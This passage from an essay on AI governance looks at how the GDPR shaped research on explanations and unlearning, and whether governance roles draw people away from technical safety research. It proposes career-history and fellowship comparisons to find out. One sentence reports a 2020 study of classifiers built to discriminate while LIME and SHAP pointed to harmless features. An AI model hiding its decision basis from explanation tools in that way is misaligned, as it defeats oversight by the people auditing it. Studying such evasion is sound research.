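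This research solved more of its legal problem than unlearning did, probably because the problem was easier. A company can calculate what would have changed a decision without knowing what the model's weights contain, whereas erasure depends on knowing this. But a lender giving a counterfactual explanation can choose which change to mention, and one person's explanation cannot reveal a disparity between groups. Methods that estimate how much each detail contributed to a score can also mislead. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated while two popular methods of this kind, LIME and SHAP, pointed to harmless features.

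The GDPR doesn't account for all research on explainable AI. LIME was published in 2016, two years before the GDPR took effect, and the US military research agency DARPA announced a large programme on explainable AI the same year. More recent work on what happens inside language models grew mainly out of AI safety research. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 657 papers on it in 2025, up from 69 in 2021, with only about $1 million in recorded grants. No law required this work, and companies and universities probably paid for most of it.

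### What these people would otherwise have done

Unlearning and counterfactual explanations show that a legal duty can attract researchers to a technical problem, but not that it increased the total amount of research, because those researchers might otherwise have worked on something equally useful. It is also hard to judge how much technical research was lost to governance without knowing what the people working in governance would otherwise have done. The EU's AI Office accounts for about 50 of the 500 non-technical staff in McAleese's figures. Its technical specialists might have become alignment researchers, but its lawyers probably would not have.

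The loss of a few experienced researchers could matter more than you would expect from the headcounts. Resolution's founders say a shortage of such people is one obstacle to spending the available money, and admit that their own recruitment may make it worse. But work on more powerful AI systems also competes for these people. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimates that AI companies' investment in safety roles looks like "a rounding error" beside their spending on those systems. Someone who turned down a government job might have gone to work on them instead.

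Career histories would help show whether governance drew people away from technical research. Researchers could list everyone who published technical safety work in 2021 or 2022 and record how each person divided their time in every later year. If 15 out of 300 had moved into governance and 60 into building more capable models, governance would not be the main reason technical research lost people. The record should also include people who moved from governance into technical research, and people like Irving, whose government job turned out to involve research.

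Career histories would still not show what someone who moved into governance would have done otherwise. Fellowships that train people for AI policy could provide better evidence because they reject many applicants. Researchers could compare applicants with technical backgrounds who were narrowly accepted with similar applicants who were narrowly rejected. If many more of the rejected group were doing technical safety research three years later, the fellowships would be drawing people away from it. If most of the rejected group had gone into product development or ordinary consulting, the fellowships would have taken few people from technical research. The Alignment Project could run the same comparison on its grants by checking how many of the proposals it narrowly rejected went ahead with other funding.
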